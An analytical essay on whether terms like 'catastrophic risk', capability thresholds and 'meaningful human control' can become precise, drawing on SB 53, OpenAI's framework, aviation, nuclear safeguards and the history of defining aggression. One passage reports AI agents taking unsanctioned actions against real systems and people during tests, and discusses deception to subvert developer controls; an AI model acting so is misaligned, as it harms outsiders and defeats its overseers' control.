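# Can vague legal and technical terms for dangerous AI capability be made precise over time?

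## The terms at issue and what it means to make them precise

Laws, company policies and draft treaties on dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) use general terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "meaningful human control" to define duties. These terms determine when a developer has to report an event or stop a project, and when an army has to keep a person in charge of a weapon. Each term clearly applies to some cases and clearly does not apply to others, but there are also borderline cases, in which informed people agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the term applies. Making a term precise means reducing the number of borderline cases. Courts, regulators and engineers settle old ones over time, but new AI systems create more, so a term becomes more precise only if borderline cases are settled faster than new ones appear.

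### Three specimens

In September 2025 California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a transparency law for developers of the most capable AI models. AGORA's archive copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025), defines its central term, catastrophic risk, as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to harm above stated figures for deaths, injuries or damage. Developers apply the term first. A company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model above a set size must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise its risk assessments when it deploys a new model. Employees who work on safety must also apply the term, because danger "resulting from a catastrophic risk" is one of the two grounds for whistleblower protection under the law. Courts apply it only later, when the Attorney General sues for a civil penalty of up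 to $1 million per violation or an employee sues over retaliation.

The second example is a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the upper threshold is "Critical", for abilities that carry a real risk of opening a new kind of route to severe harm, one "with no ready precedent". An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. A Critical model needs safeguards while it is still in development, and the 2025 text called for a halt to further development until the company had specified them. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI placed a model at this level for the first time, for its ability to attack computer systems. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is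 rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the framework was under revision. OpenAI therefore writes and applies the threshold that binds it, and can also change it.

"Meaningful human control" comes from diplomacy. Campaigners and many governments use it for the role they want humans to keep in controlling weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2026), a negotiating draft from the UN expert group CCW GGE on LAWS, uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". No treaty on such weapons exists yet, so this wording has no legal force. If similar wording entered into force, each government would apply it to its own arsenal, and no court would have automatic authority to correct a government that misapplied it. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*,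 the November 2026 talks ended with a promise to work towards a possible framework by 2028, which may or may not be binding.

### Four kinds of unclarity

People who call all of these terms vague conflate four problems, and a remedy for one can be useless for another.

Ambiguity is the simplest. An expression has two distinct readings and the text does not settle which one applies. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents for definitions of "AI model" and "AI system", and found no consistent line between the two. It matters because some laws, the European Union's AI Act among them, put separate duties on whoever supplies each. In a Chinese case over a chatbot application called AlienChat, the court convicted the application's developers of producing obscene material.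 It placed the fault with them and not with the underlying model, because components added around the model had drawn out the behaviour. Sun and colleagues propose that "model" should mean the trained parameters and architecture, and "system" the model plus everything else, including the interface. Whether or not lawmakers take up that proposal, ambiguity yields to careful drafting. (A trap of the same sort lies in the word "critical". For OpenAI it marks a level of ability, while a "critical safety incident" in SB 53 is an event, and a model can be Critical without any incident.)

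A vague term has one meaning but no clear boundary. OpenAI's lower biological threshold, called "High", covers a model that gives "novice" actors meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. This is a threshold of uplift, meaning how much the system improves a person's success at a harmful task over what they could do without it. A commentary on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the wording could mean 0.01% of novices or all of them. More facts would not resolve this. If a trial showed that the model enabled three novices in a hundred, two experts could accept the result and still disagree about whether it met the threshold. A specific cutoff would resolve it, even a somewhat arbitrary one, and OpenAI has set one elsewhere. One test for Critical self-improvement is whether the model brings about a generation's worth of progress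 in a fifth of the time that such progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". "Several" is still vague, though far less so than "rapid" would have been.

Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle, described a different problem in his 1945 essay "Verifiability" and named it open texture. People may agree on how to use a word in every case so far, then meet a case that nobody provided for. Waismann imagined an animal that looks and behaves like a cat and then grows to a gigantic size. Our rules for using the word "cat" don't settle whether it still applies. He argued that more accurate rules can remedy vagueness, but no set of rules can cover every unforeseen case. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law in *The Concept of Law* (1961), broadening it somewhat to include ordinary vagueness. His example was a rule against vehicles in a park, which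 plainly covers a car. If nobody thought of electric toy cars when making the rule, the official who meets the first one has to choose between the quiet of the park and the children's pleasure. Hart thought that making this choice also makes the rule's purpose more definite.

The behavior of AI agents may have exposed an ambiguity in SB 53 within a year of its enactment. Under the law, one kind of critical safety incident is a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exception is easy to apply when a test is isolated from the outside world. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes disclosures in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute and two developers that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against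 real systems and people during capability tests. The Institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs. It is unclear whether an agent that deceives its developer during a hacking test to reach a stranger's server is still within the context of the evaluation. The disclosed events may not have met the rest of the clause, but its wording had seemed settled until agents began to act outside the confines of their tests.

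The last problem is that people may disagree about a term because their values differ. In "Essentially Contested Concepts" (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some terms, such as "democracy" and "art", invite disputes that no definition can end. People use such a term as praise for something with several parts, but they rank the parts differently according to their values, and each side knows that others use the term differently. "Meaningful human control" may be such a term. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) treats a user's functional understanding of the weapon as a key component of control. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the UN group's final report, which lost its references to predictability and explainability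 in the process. Someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill and someone who thinks lawful results are enough can know all the same facts about a weapon and still disagree about whether a human controls it, and a more precise definition would only adopt one side's view.

Gallie's explanation does not fit every persistent dispute, though. According to a March 2026 Reuters report carried by ThePrint, Russia and the United States oppose any new binding instrument, arguing that existing law is sufficient. A government can hold that position while fully understanding the term.

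A single term can also have several of these problems at once. California's definition contains exact figures, but it also covers certain conduct by a model with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and the diplomats disagree over the word "meaningful".

### Routes to precision

Lawyers distinguish between rules and open norms. The content of a rule, such as a speed limit, is fixed in advance, while whoever applies an open norm, such as "reasonable" or "adequate", decides what it means in that case. SB 53 uses both, since "more than 50 people" is a rule and "foreseeable and material" is an open norm. An open norm can become more precise in five ways.

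- Court rulings: a judge decides one dispute and gives reasons, and later judges treat like cases alike.
- Agency rules and guidance: a legislature leaves the detail to a regulator, which issues binding rules or publishes its own reading of the term.
- Technical standards: a standards body, regulator or industry group publishes a specification or test method, and lawmakers refer to it.
- Negotiated definitions: the parties bargain over a text until enough of them accept it, or all of them where the forum works by consensus.
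- Settled practice: the people who apply a term come to apply it alike, until anyone who departs from the habit has to explain why.

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) gives working examples of two of these. The engineering body SAE International sorted driving automation into six levels in its standard J3016, and policy makers in the United States and the European Union adopted the levels. An advisory group of European data protection authorities defined "automated decision-making", a term in EU privacy law, as making decisions by technological means without human involvement. Schuett is more skeptical of leaving a bad definition to judges. He argues that this only changes who has to solve the problem, since case law would have to meet the same demands as a statute. He acknowledges that lawyers from common-law countries, who are used to judge-made definitions, tend to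 see this differently.

Negotiators have produced some text on weapons. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that watches over the law of war, called the description of autonomous weapons in the July 2026 draft "workable and principled". According to a UN transcript, the expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. There are also faint signs of settled practice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to "foreseeable and material risks" from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of its models, which is nearly California's wording. However, similar wording is weak evidence of shared judgement. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "severe harm" at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while California's thresholds are 50 people and one billion dollars.

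*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 researchers from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, was an early call for regulating dangerous AI capabilities. It proposed regulating models that could have "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", such as enabling a non-expert to make a new biological weapon, but acknowledged that nobody knew how dangerous a capability must be to qualify. One suggestion was that an expert regulator keep a list of such capabilities and revise it as technology and society change.

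Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that a list of capabilities has drawbacks. It does not tell a developer, before training starts, whether the planned model will have one of them. The regulator might revise the list too slowly to keep up with the field, or keep adding entries until the list burdened harmless work. A legislature could restrain the regulator by naming the factors to weigh, such as the scale and probability of the harm, but Anderljung and colleagues expected those estimates to be "exceedingly difficult and contentious". The regulator would therefore be responsible for making the term precise, but it is unclear whether it could do so.

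It also matters which documents contain the precise definitions. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that host no leading developer. Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Definitions clustered in guidance and strategy papers, where a mistake does the least harm.

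### Precise and still wrong

Precision is one of several requirements for a good legal definition. Schuett derives six from constitutional principles and drafting practice in the European Union and the United States. A definition must not be over-inclusive, covering cases that need no regulation given the law's purpose, or under-inclusive, missing cases that do. It must be precise enough to show clearly whether a case falls under it, and people without expert knowledge should in principle be able to understand it. It should be practicable, so that officials can apply it with little effort and the information they usually have. It should also be flexible enough to accommodate technical progress.

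The size limit in SB 53 shows that a term can be very precise without accurately tracking danger. The law defines a "frontier model" as one whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations, but computing power is only a measurable proxy for danger. The definition covers a huge model with no dangerous ability and misses a small dangerous one. The legislature conceded in its findings that smaller developers' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. The threshold will also become outdated, because better algorithms produce the same ability with less computing, as Anderljung and colleagues pointed out. California therefore ordered a yearly review of the definitions that decide which models and developers the law covers, but not of the definition of "catastrophic risk".

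Schuett thought that regulators would do better to define capabilities than to define "AI". He rated capability definitions as precise, since a system either can physically manipulate its surroundings or cannot, and as flexible. His view probably does not hold for the thresholds now in use, because the abilities they describe (helping novices, attacking "hardened" targets) come in degrees. His own sample definition of recursive self-improvement, "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance", would cover much of ordinary machine learning. OpenAI's one-fifth test is much narrower, but it relies on a 2024 baseline that will mean less each year. Drafters can often make a term more precise by making it less flexible, and much of the disagreement about AI terms is over whether that is worth doing.

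### Three positions and five questions

One position is that rulings, regulators and technical standards will make the terms precise by settling borderline cases one by one, as happened with safety terms in aviation and in the inspection of nuclear material. A second is that there will be a definitional deadlock, in which the parties never agree on what a term covers, or agree on words that don't resolve the dispute, as states did for decades over what counts as "aggression". A third is that lawmakers should keep the terms open on purpose, because a fixed line goes out of date and lets developers see exactly how close they may come to it.

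They part on five questions of fact.

1. Is the quarrel over human control about meaning or about being bound? If the reluctant governments understand the term and reject the obligation, no definition will move them.
2. Can anyone measure dangerous capability well enough to fix a threshold? Without measurement, a line on paper leaves the borderline cases where they were.
3. Do statutory definitions with numbers catch the events that legislators had in mind? Those who would keep the terms open expect the numbers to miss.
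4. Do rulings accumulate, and who makes them? Precision through use needs a stream of reasoned public decisions, and a company that judges its own model need not supply one.
5. Do technical standards fix the threshold or only the procedure for checking it? In a September 2026 post that Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes, OpenAI said that standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Companies could agree on all of that and still disagree about how much danger is too much.

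## The case that use makes vague terms precise

Legislators often use vague terms because they are quick to write, and other people then have to work out what the terms cover. On the optimistic view, this work makes the terms precise. Settling a term's meaning once saves judges, regulators and engineers from arguing about it every time they apply it, so the more often they use the term, the more reason they have to settle it.

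### What rules and open norms cost

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) puts this reasoning into economic terms. Rules cost more to create than open norms (Kaplow's "standards"), because lawmakers have to study the problem in advance, including cases that may never arise. Open norms cost more to use, because a company has to predict how a court would judge its plans, and the court later has to decide both what the company did and what the law required.

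Let R be the cost of writing the rule and S the cost of writing the open norm. Let r and s be the costs of applying the rule and the norm once, and n the number of applications. An application is any time someone has to work out what the law requires, such as when a company plans a product or a court decides a dispute.

- Cost of the rule: R + n × r
- Cost of the open norm: S + n × s

The rule costs more to write and less to apply, so it is cheaper overall once the number of applications, n, exceeds (R − S) / (s − r). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rule costs $10 million to write and $1,000 each time it is applied, while the open norm costs $1 million to write and $10,000 each time. The rule is then cheaper beyond 1,000 applications.

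Precedent changes the comparison because it can turn parts of an open norm into rules. If a court holds that a certain safeguard was inadequate, and later courts follow the decision, applying that part of the norm costs about as much as applying a rule. If it takes k applications to reach that point, the open norm costs S + k × s + (n − k) × r. The table uses the same invented numbers and sets k at 2,000.

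| | 20 applications | 100,000 applications |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | $10.02 million | $110 million |
| Open norm that courts never settle | $1.2 million | $1,001 million |
| Open norm that courts settle after 2,000 applications | $1.2 million | $119 million |

When people apply a term 100,000 times, an open norm that courts settle costs only a little more than a rule written at the start, and judges choose its content with real cases in front of them. The open norm is much cheaper than the rule with only 20 applications, but it stays vague because courts never see enough cases to settle it. The model therefore supports the view that use makes vague terms precise only for terms that people apply often.

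It is unclear which column dangerous AI belongs in. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, which suggests the first column. But developers have to apply a term like "catastrophic risk" at each risk assessment, and employees have to apply it before they report a danger. That probably adds up to hundreds of applications rather than twenty, though few would reach a court, and an application that nobody outside the company sees creates no precedent.

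The formula also leaves out harm. Kaplow considers it, arguing that people are more likely to comply with the law if they can find out cheaply what it requires. Suppose that uncertainty about an open norm adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 billion disaster (the damage figure in SB 53) to each application. The added expected harm is $1 million per application, and the rule becomes cheaper from the ninth application instead of the thousandth. Rare use is therefore a weak argument for an open norm when mistakes are very expensive.

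This calculation depends on the rule drawing the line in the right place, and critics object that rules tend to cover harmless cases and miss harmful ones. Kaplow answers by separating how detailed a law is from when it gets its content. California's computing limit is crude because it uses a single quantity, and a court that looked only at computing power would make the same errors. A legislature could instead write a long rule that combined computing power with test results and intended use. That rule would take more work to write, and the legislature would have to know which details matter.

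### Principles first, rules later

Lack of knowledge is the main obstacle to writing precise rules for frontier AI. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that governments begin with high-level principles (open norms), such as a duty to keep risks "to an acceptable level", and specify them over time. In Kaplow's terms, a good rule about dangerous capability is very expensive to write today, perhaps prohibitively so, because the research behind it does not exist. The cost falls as researchers learn more, so lawmakers can wait to write the rule until it is affordable.

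Schuett and colleagues ask how specific, at most, any requirement should be and who should specify it. They think a highly specific rule makes sense only where people understand the risk and know what behaviour would reduce it. They applied these questions to nine safety practices from a 2023 UK government paper. For one of these, the duty to have a policy with capability thresholds, like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, they advised against detail "for now". The risks were changing fast, and attempts to set thresholds had only just begun. No best practice existed for testing dangerous abilities, and experts disagreed about which safeguards each ability called for. A law could require a developer to have such a policy and describe its main parts, but should not yet contain the thresholds themselves. But they thought regulators could already list the kinds of information that developers must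 report about their models.

They did not want to hand the job to a standards body either, because the companies had most of the expertise, along with the private information about what models can do. They proposed that companies write the detailed policies and regulators judge them, because it is much easier to assess a safety practice than to specify one. A developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Regulators might also work permanently in the developers' offices. Over the years, regulators would see which practices work, develop their own expertise, and turn the good practices into rules.

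This is a recommendation with a mild prediction (the approach "should likely become more rule-based"), and it rests on seven stated assumptions. It assumes that people understand the risks poorly, that many safety practices are new, and that regulators know less than developers. It also assumes that developers are best placed to invent safety practices and rich enough to cope with legal uncertainty, while regulators are better at judging practices than at writing detailed rules. The last assumption is that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest. Schuett and colleagues admit that this could support either principles or rules, because a company that cannot be trusted to interpret a principle may also exploit the gaps in a rule, as Volkswagen did when it cheated on diesel emissions tests. They accept that more rules might be better from the start if any of the assumptions fails.

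SB 53 resembles the first stage of this plan, since developers write their own frameworks. But the plan depends on someone judging whether a framework's thresholds are good enough, and California did not create a regulator to do that. The companies' practice can therefore accumulate for years without anyone turning it into rules.

### How "extremely improbable" became one in a billion

Aviation is the optimists' best example. For decades, US regulations required large aircraft to have systems designed so that any failure preventing "continued safe flight and landing" is "extremely improbable" (as reproduced by CustomsMobile). On its own, "extremely improbable" is about as vague as "foreseeable and material". One engineer might take it to mean one chance in ten thousand, and another one in a trillion.

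Engineers now read "extremely improbable" as an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. They reached that figure by taking the historical rate of crashes caused by system failures and dividing it among the failures that could cause a crash.

1. In the usual account, large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. That gives one accident from system failure per 10 million hours, or 10^-7 per hour.
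2. A new design should do better than the old record, so the target for all of an aircraft's systems together became less than 10^-7 per hour.
3. An aircraft has many systems that could fail in a fatal way. The International Federation of Airworthiness, an aviation safety body, explains that the calculation assumes 100 such failure conditions in a typical large aircraft.
4. Dividing 10^-7 by 100 leaves each failure condition with a limit of 10^-9 per hour.

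The figure of 100 failure conditions is a round assumption. With 1,000, the same target would have produced a limit of 10^-10. How engineers count them also matters, because treating one failure condition as two gives the aircraft twice the allowance.

The number fits the ordinary meaning of "extremely improbable" fairly well for a single failure condition, but not for the aircraft as a whole. The European guidance, which the training firm SassoFia (2024) reproduces, describes an extremely improbable failure as one that nobody expects during the combined working lives of all aircraft of a type. A successful type might have 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, for a total of 450 million hours. A failure at exactly the limit would happen 0.45 times on average in that fleet. If all 100 failure conditions were exactly at the limit, the fleet would average 45 catastrophic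 failures.

The FAA (1982), the US aviation regulator, issued its first circular on the subject because aircraft had become too complicated for engineers to judge the effects of certain failures responsibly from conventional analysis, tests and historical data, even though more depended on their judgement than before. The circular offered quantitative and qualitative methods of analysis. The FAA revised it in 1988 and again in 2024, so it has worked on the meaning of two words for more than forty years, with little involvement from courts.

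The numbers supplement judgement and have never replaced it. European regulators describe them as having become "commonly accepted as aids to engineering judgment". The FAA's current circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), has no force of law and describes one acceptable way to show compliance. A manufacturer may propose another, and the FAA may ask for more evidence if it finds that following the circular would not satisfy the regulation. The regulation also forbids designs in which one broken part could bring down the aircraft (the no-single-failure requirement), so a small probability of failure is not always enough.

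The FAA exempts certain emergency evacuation equipment from its probability requirement, because too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to calculate how likely a given scenario is. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. It treats some brake failures in a similar way, partly because the circumstances vary too much. Even in the most successful case, the regulator put numbers only on what it could calculate and used ordinary rules for some of the rest.

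### How a "significant quantity" became eight kilograms

Unlike aviation regulators, who had a long record of crashes to work from, nuclear inspectors had almost no record of the event they wanted to prevent, which is a government secretly taking material from a civilian programme to build a bomb. Inspections aim for timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but the agreements between governments and inspectors did not say how much was significant.

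The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes how SAGSI, a group of outside experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), identified four expressions in the inspectors' objective that needed figures: significant quantity, timely detection, risk of detection and the probability of a false alarm. In 1977 SAGSI proposed values as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and the agency accepted them on that basis.

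The IAEA's significant quantities have lasted nearly fifty years. The agency defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive ...". This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is uranium containing at least 20 percent of that isotope. The figures are higher for less dangerous materials, such as 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium and 20 tonnes of thorium, because a government would have to process them further before using them in a weapon.

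Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that inspectors use the quantity and the detection time to decide how often to visit each facility. The visits have to be frequent enough that nobody could remove a significant quantity between two of them. Without a court ruling or a captured bomb, the dispute over what counts as significant became a matter of weighing and accounting.

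The main objection is that the figures are too high. In *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, written for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, Cochran and Paine (1995) estimated that a builder with little technical skill could get a one-kiloton explosion from about 3 kilograms of plutonium, and a highly skilled one from about 1 kilogram. The Nagasaki bomb, some twenty times as powerful, contained about 6 kilograms. If they are right, a government could take enough for a bomb, or several small ones, and stay below the amount that inspectors plan to detect.

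Part of the reply is that critics misread the definition. The IAEA's figure allows for unavoidable losses when a builder converts the material and shapes the parts, so it should be larger than the amount in a finished weapon. Moore adds that people often wrongly call the significant quantity the minimum needed for a bomb. This reply helps, but it probably doesn't fully answer the critics. If 3 kilograms are enough for a weapon, a builder who started with 8 would have to lose 5 of them for the IAEA's figure to be right.

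The other part is about money. Moore points out that cutting the plutonium figure to 4 kilograms would require inspections about twice as often, and the IAEA is chronically short of funds, so any change is a political matter among the member states. He accepts that the system arguably has a "hole" if a government can divert enough material for a weapon unnoticed, and he wants the agency to keep the risk under review.

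Other official bodies use different thresholds. According to Moore, the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms of plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian nuclear plants, starts its highest security category at 2 kilograms of plutonium or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The physics of plutonium is the same in all three cases, but the thresholds serve different purposes. Physics narrowed the range but did not determine the exact number.

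So the optimists can claim the significant quantity as a success for precision, but it is not clearly a success for safety. It has remained in use partly because changing it would be expensive. The first number set for dangerous AI capability could likewise stay in use long after experts came to doubt it, because companies and regulators would have built their budgets around it.

### "Adequate protection" got a number and stayed open

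Regulators had many of the same advantages with nuclear power plants, but the central legal term never became precise. US law requires the NRC to ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and the Commission spent years working out what this means in practice. According to an NRC history, it issued a first policy statement on safety goals in 1983, followed by an evaluation and a final version in 1986.

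The 1986 statement starts with two qualitative goals, which the NRC reproduces in a later policy paper. The first is that nuclear plants should bring individuals "no significant additional risk to life and health". The second is that the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of generating electricity by competing technologies, and should add little to other risks. The Commission then quantified these goals. Cancer deaths from reactor operations should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer death risk from all other causes, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported. Roughly two in every thousand Americans died of cancer each year, so the goal allows about two additional deaths a year per million people exposed.

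That figure is of the same kind as aviation's, but it settled the meaning of "significant additional risk" in a policy document and left "adequate protection" in the statute as it was. The NRC notes that the policy statement "was not a regulation". It did influence how the staff decide whether to order changes at existing plants, and how they use risk estimates in other regulatory work. In 1998 the Commissioners warned the staff against adding too many quantitative guidelines to a revised version. A staff paper from the following year, NRC (1999), still listed the definition of adequate protection among the issues to discuss. A later article from the American Nuclear Society proposed a definition of the term for the Department of Energy, with verbal and numerical criteria modeled on the NRC's, which would have been unnecessary if practice had settled the term's meaning.

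The NRC has probably not set a number for "adequate protection" because so much depends on the term. It can order a safety improvement that is necessary for adequate protection whatever it costs, while other improvements at existing plants generally have to be worth their cost. A number would fix the point at which cost stops mattering. Plant owners would fight a strict number, critics of nuclear power would fight a lax one, and the Commission would lose the freedom to decide on the facts of each plant. It could adopt a number for a goal much more easily because nobody could lose a licence for missing it.

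US nuclear regulation, an example Schuett and colleagues use, also counts against the idea that norms naturally harden into rules, because it moved in the opposite direction. Regulators began with specific requirements meant to keep the risk of a meltdown acceptable. These were burdensome and did not prevent the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. From the 1990s the NRC moved towards principles, because growing knowledge had shown that the existing rules were aimed at the wrong things. Schuett and colleagues conclude that the right level of detail can move in either direction over time, which is a more modest claim than their title makes.

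### What the successes had in common

The people who gave "extremely improbable" and "significant quantity" their numbers could estimate the danger. In aviation, they had millions of flight hours with enough crashes to give a rate. In safeguards, they could use physics to calculate roughly how much plutonium an explosion needs, even if nobody had ever been caught diverting any. The NRC could also estimate reactor risk, so being able to estimate the danger cannot have been sufficient to make a term precise.

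In both cases, one body also had the authority to set the number. The FAA decides whether a large aircraft gets its US certificate, and the IAEA decides how its own inspectors plan their visits, so neither had to persuade everyone that its figure was the true meaning of the words. The FAA adopted its figure only as guidance, and the IAEA adopted its own only as provisional planning values, which probably gave opponents less reason to resist. The NRC had authority over "adequate protection" but chose not to use it to fix a number.

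Finally, what they measured stayed the same. Plutonium behaves today as it did in 1977. Aircraft have changed a great deal since 1982, but the regulators tied their number to crashes per flight hour, not to any particular design, so they could keep using it when computers took over work from cables and pulleys.

Schuett and colleagues do not claim that AI met any of these three conditions when they wrote. They describe the testing of models as "more art than science", regulators as short of expertise, and the risks as rapidly evolving. But they claim that the first two conditions can be met if researchers develop better tests and governments hire experts and give a regulator the power to demand information and reject bad practices. Anderljung and colleagues had the same hope in 2023 when they suggested that an expert regulator keep the list of dangerous capabilities. Both proposals are plausible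 plans for creating the conditions of success. However, AI regulators start from a worse position than nuclear regulators did. As Schuett and colleagues point out, the US military developed nuclear technology first, so the early regulators knew more about it than the industry, whereas AI companies know more than their regulators.

Neither proposal assumes that AI will stop changing. The optimists' best argument is that it doesn't have to, because a regulator could copy aviation and tie its numerical threshold to the harm. California has already done half of this. SB 53 sets figures for deaths and damage, which will mean the same in ten years however much the models change. But it gives no figure for probability, requiring only that a risk be "foreseeable and material". Aviation regulators did the opposite, putting a number on the probability of a failure and describing its severity in words.

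Filling that gap would take the same steps as the aviation calculation, and it is hard to see how anyone could carry them out today. Nobody has a rate of AI catastrophes to start from. The flight hour has no obvious counterpart either, because exposure could be measured in years of a model's availability, conversations, or tasks that an agent carries out. And the list of ways a model could contribute to mass harm grows with its abilities, so no assumed number of failure conditions would stay reasonable for long. Such a calculation might eventually be possible for an accident inside a company's own data centre. But a terrorist's use of a model looks more like the emergency evacuations that the FAA exempted, since the outcome depends on what many people decide to do. For those evacuations, the regulator required certain features and tests instead of setting a probability.

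## The case that the deadlock over aggression will recur

No authority can settle what a term means for governments negotiating a treaty, as the US aviation regulator did for "extremely improbable". Pessimists about AI terms therefore expect something like the long effort to define "aggression", which began in the early 1920s. Governments agreed on a text in 1974 and on a version for criminal trials in 2010, but by the end of November 2026 no international court had tried anyone under the 2010 version. The lesson for AI depends on whether governments were deadlocked over what the word means or over who would apply it and to whom.

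### Chamberlain's objection

Members of the League of Nations, founded after the First World War, promised to protect one another against external aggression, so they needed a way to identify the aggressor. Wilmshurst recounts in *Definition of Aggression*, a history for the UN's legal library, that a League committee wanted an exact definition, failed to write one, and instead listed factors for the League's Council to weigh.

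The Geneva Protocol of 1924, a draft treaty that never entered into force, aimed in part at "the effective condemnation of aggressive war" (quoted in Miller, *The Geneva Protocol*). It presumed that a state at war was the aggressor if it had refused to settle the dispute peacefully. Ramsay MacDonald, who was British prime minister when diplomats drafted the Protocol, was still defending this presumption from the opposition benches in November 1927. On his test, the aggressor is the party that refuses to go to arbitration or to carry out the award. Such a refusal is a proxy for aggression, and it is much easier to verify than who provoked the war.

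In 1927, just after the League's Assembly had declared all wars of aggression prohibited without defining them, a member of parliament asked, "If we cannot define aggression, what is the use of putting in the words?" (Hansard, 1927). Austen Chamberlain, the foreign secretary, answered that wars of aggression are easier to recognise than to define, and that it was wiser to let the competent authority decide once it had the facts.

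Chamberlain gave his full argument eight days later, in reply to MacDonald. He argued that people who write strict rules for circumstances they cannot foresee may find that "by some unhappy turn" in the wording they have named the victim as the aggressor. A real aggressor will study the definition, conform to it carefully, and escape blame because it is so precise. A definition would therefore be "a trap for the innocent and a sign-post for the guilty". Chamberlain also cited the Italian jurist Vittorio Scialoja's remark that an aggressor with a little diplomatic skill will arrange to be attacked.

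Chamberlain's objection goes beyond the usual complaint that rules catch the wrong cases. A badly drawn speed limit misses some dangerous drivers by accident, but he thought a badly drawn definition of aggression would miss the very governments it was meant to catch, because they would plan around it.

His alternative also had a weakness, because it relied on the competent authority to decide. When Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, no definition constrained the League, yet it took well over a year to reach a judgement and never imposed sanctions.

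### A precise definition that failed and a court that had none

The definition that came closest to a speed limit appeared in 1933. Maxim Litvinov, the Soviet foreign minister, proposed to a disarmament conference that the aggressor should be whichever state first committed one of several listed acts. A committee under the Greek diplomat Nicolas Politis reworked the draft in May. Its list had five items:

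- declaring war on another state
- invading its territory, with or without a declaration of war
- attacking its territory, ships or aircraft
- blockading its coasts or ports
- supporting armed bands that had invaded it, or refusing to cut off their help

Under both texts, a government also could not justify an attack by citing the other country's political system or a revolution there.

The conference never adopted the list, but in July the Soviet Union adopted it in three conventions that it signed in London with ten other states. Finland joined later. By the summer of 1940, Soviet troops had entered the territory of six of these states: Poland, Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania. Before it attacked Finland, the Soviet government claimed that Finnish guns had shelled its soldiers at the village of Mainila. Most historians think the Soviets staged the incident.

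This example strongly supports Scialoja's argument. But the definition failed because the conventions gave no court the power to apply the list to a government that had signed it, not because the definition was vague. Few people outside the Soviet Union doubted that it was the invader, and the League expelled it two weeks after the attack.

At Nuremberg in 1945 the situation was reversed. Robert Jackson, the American negotiator and later chief prosecutor, wanted the tribunal's charter to include a definition modelled on the 1933 list. He worried that the defendants would otherwise argue that Germany had been provoked, threatened or strangled economically. The Soviet and French negotiators resisted, and the final charter made it a crime to plan or wage "a war of aggression" without defining the term. The judges still convicted twelve defendants of crimes against peace, because they had the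 minutes of meetings at which Hitler announced his plans and the invasions that followed were clear cases of aggression.

The tribunal's one question of classification was how to describe Germany's takeovers of Austria and Czechoslovakia, which met almost no armed resistance. It called them "acts of aggression" and reserved "wars of aggression" for the invasions of Poland and the countries attacked after it. Later negotiators had to decide how much of this distinction to keep.

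### How the United Nations got to a text

When governments founded the United Nations in 1945, several wanted its Charter to define aggression. The majority on the committee considering the question refused, partly because modern techniques of warfare made it very difficult to define every case. The Charter instead made the Security Council responsible for determining whether there was a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace, or an act of aggression. Each of the Council's five permanent members could veto its decisions.

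The Soviet Union reintroduced its list in 1950, the year the Korean War began, and the General Assembly sent it to the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts. The Commission tried to write a general definition instead of a list but could not agree on one. Its special rapporteur concluded that aggression "by its very essence, is not susceptible of definition". The Assembly nonetheless declared in 1952 that a definition was both "possible and desirable" and appointed a committee of fifteen states to write it.

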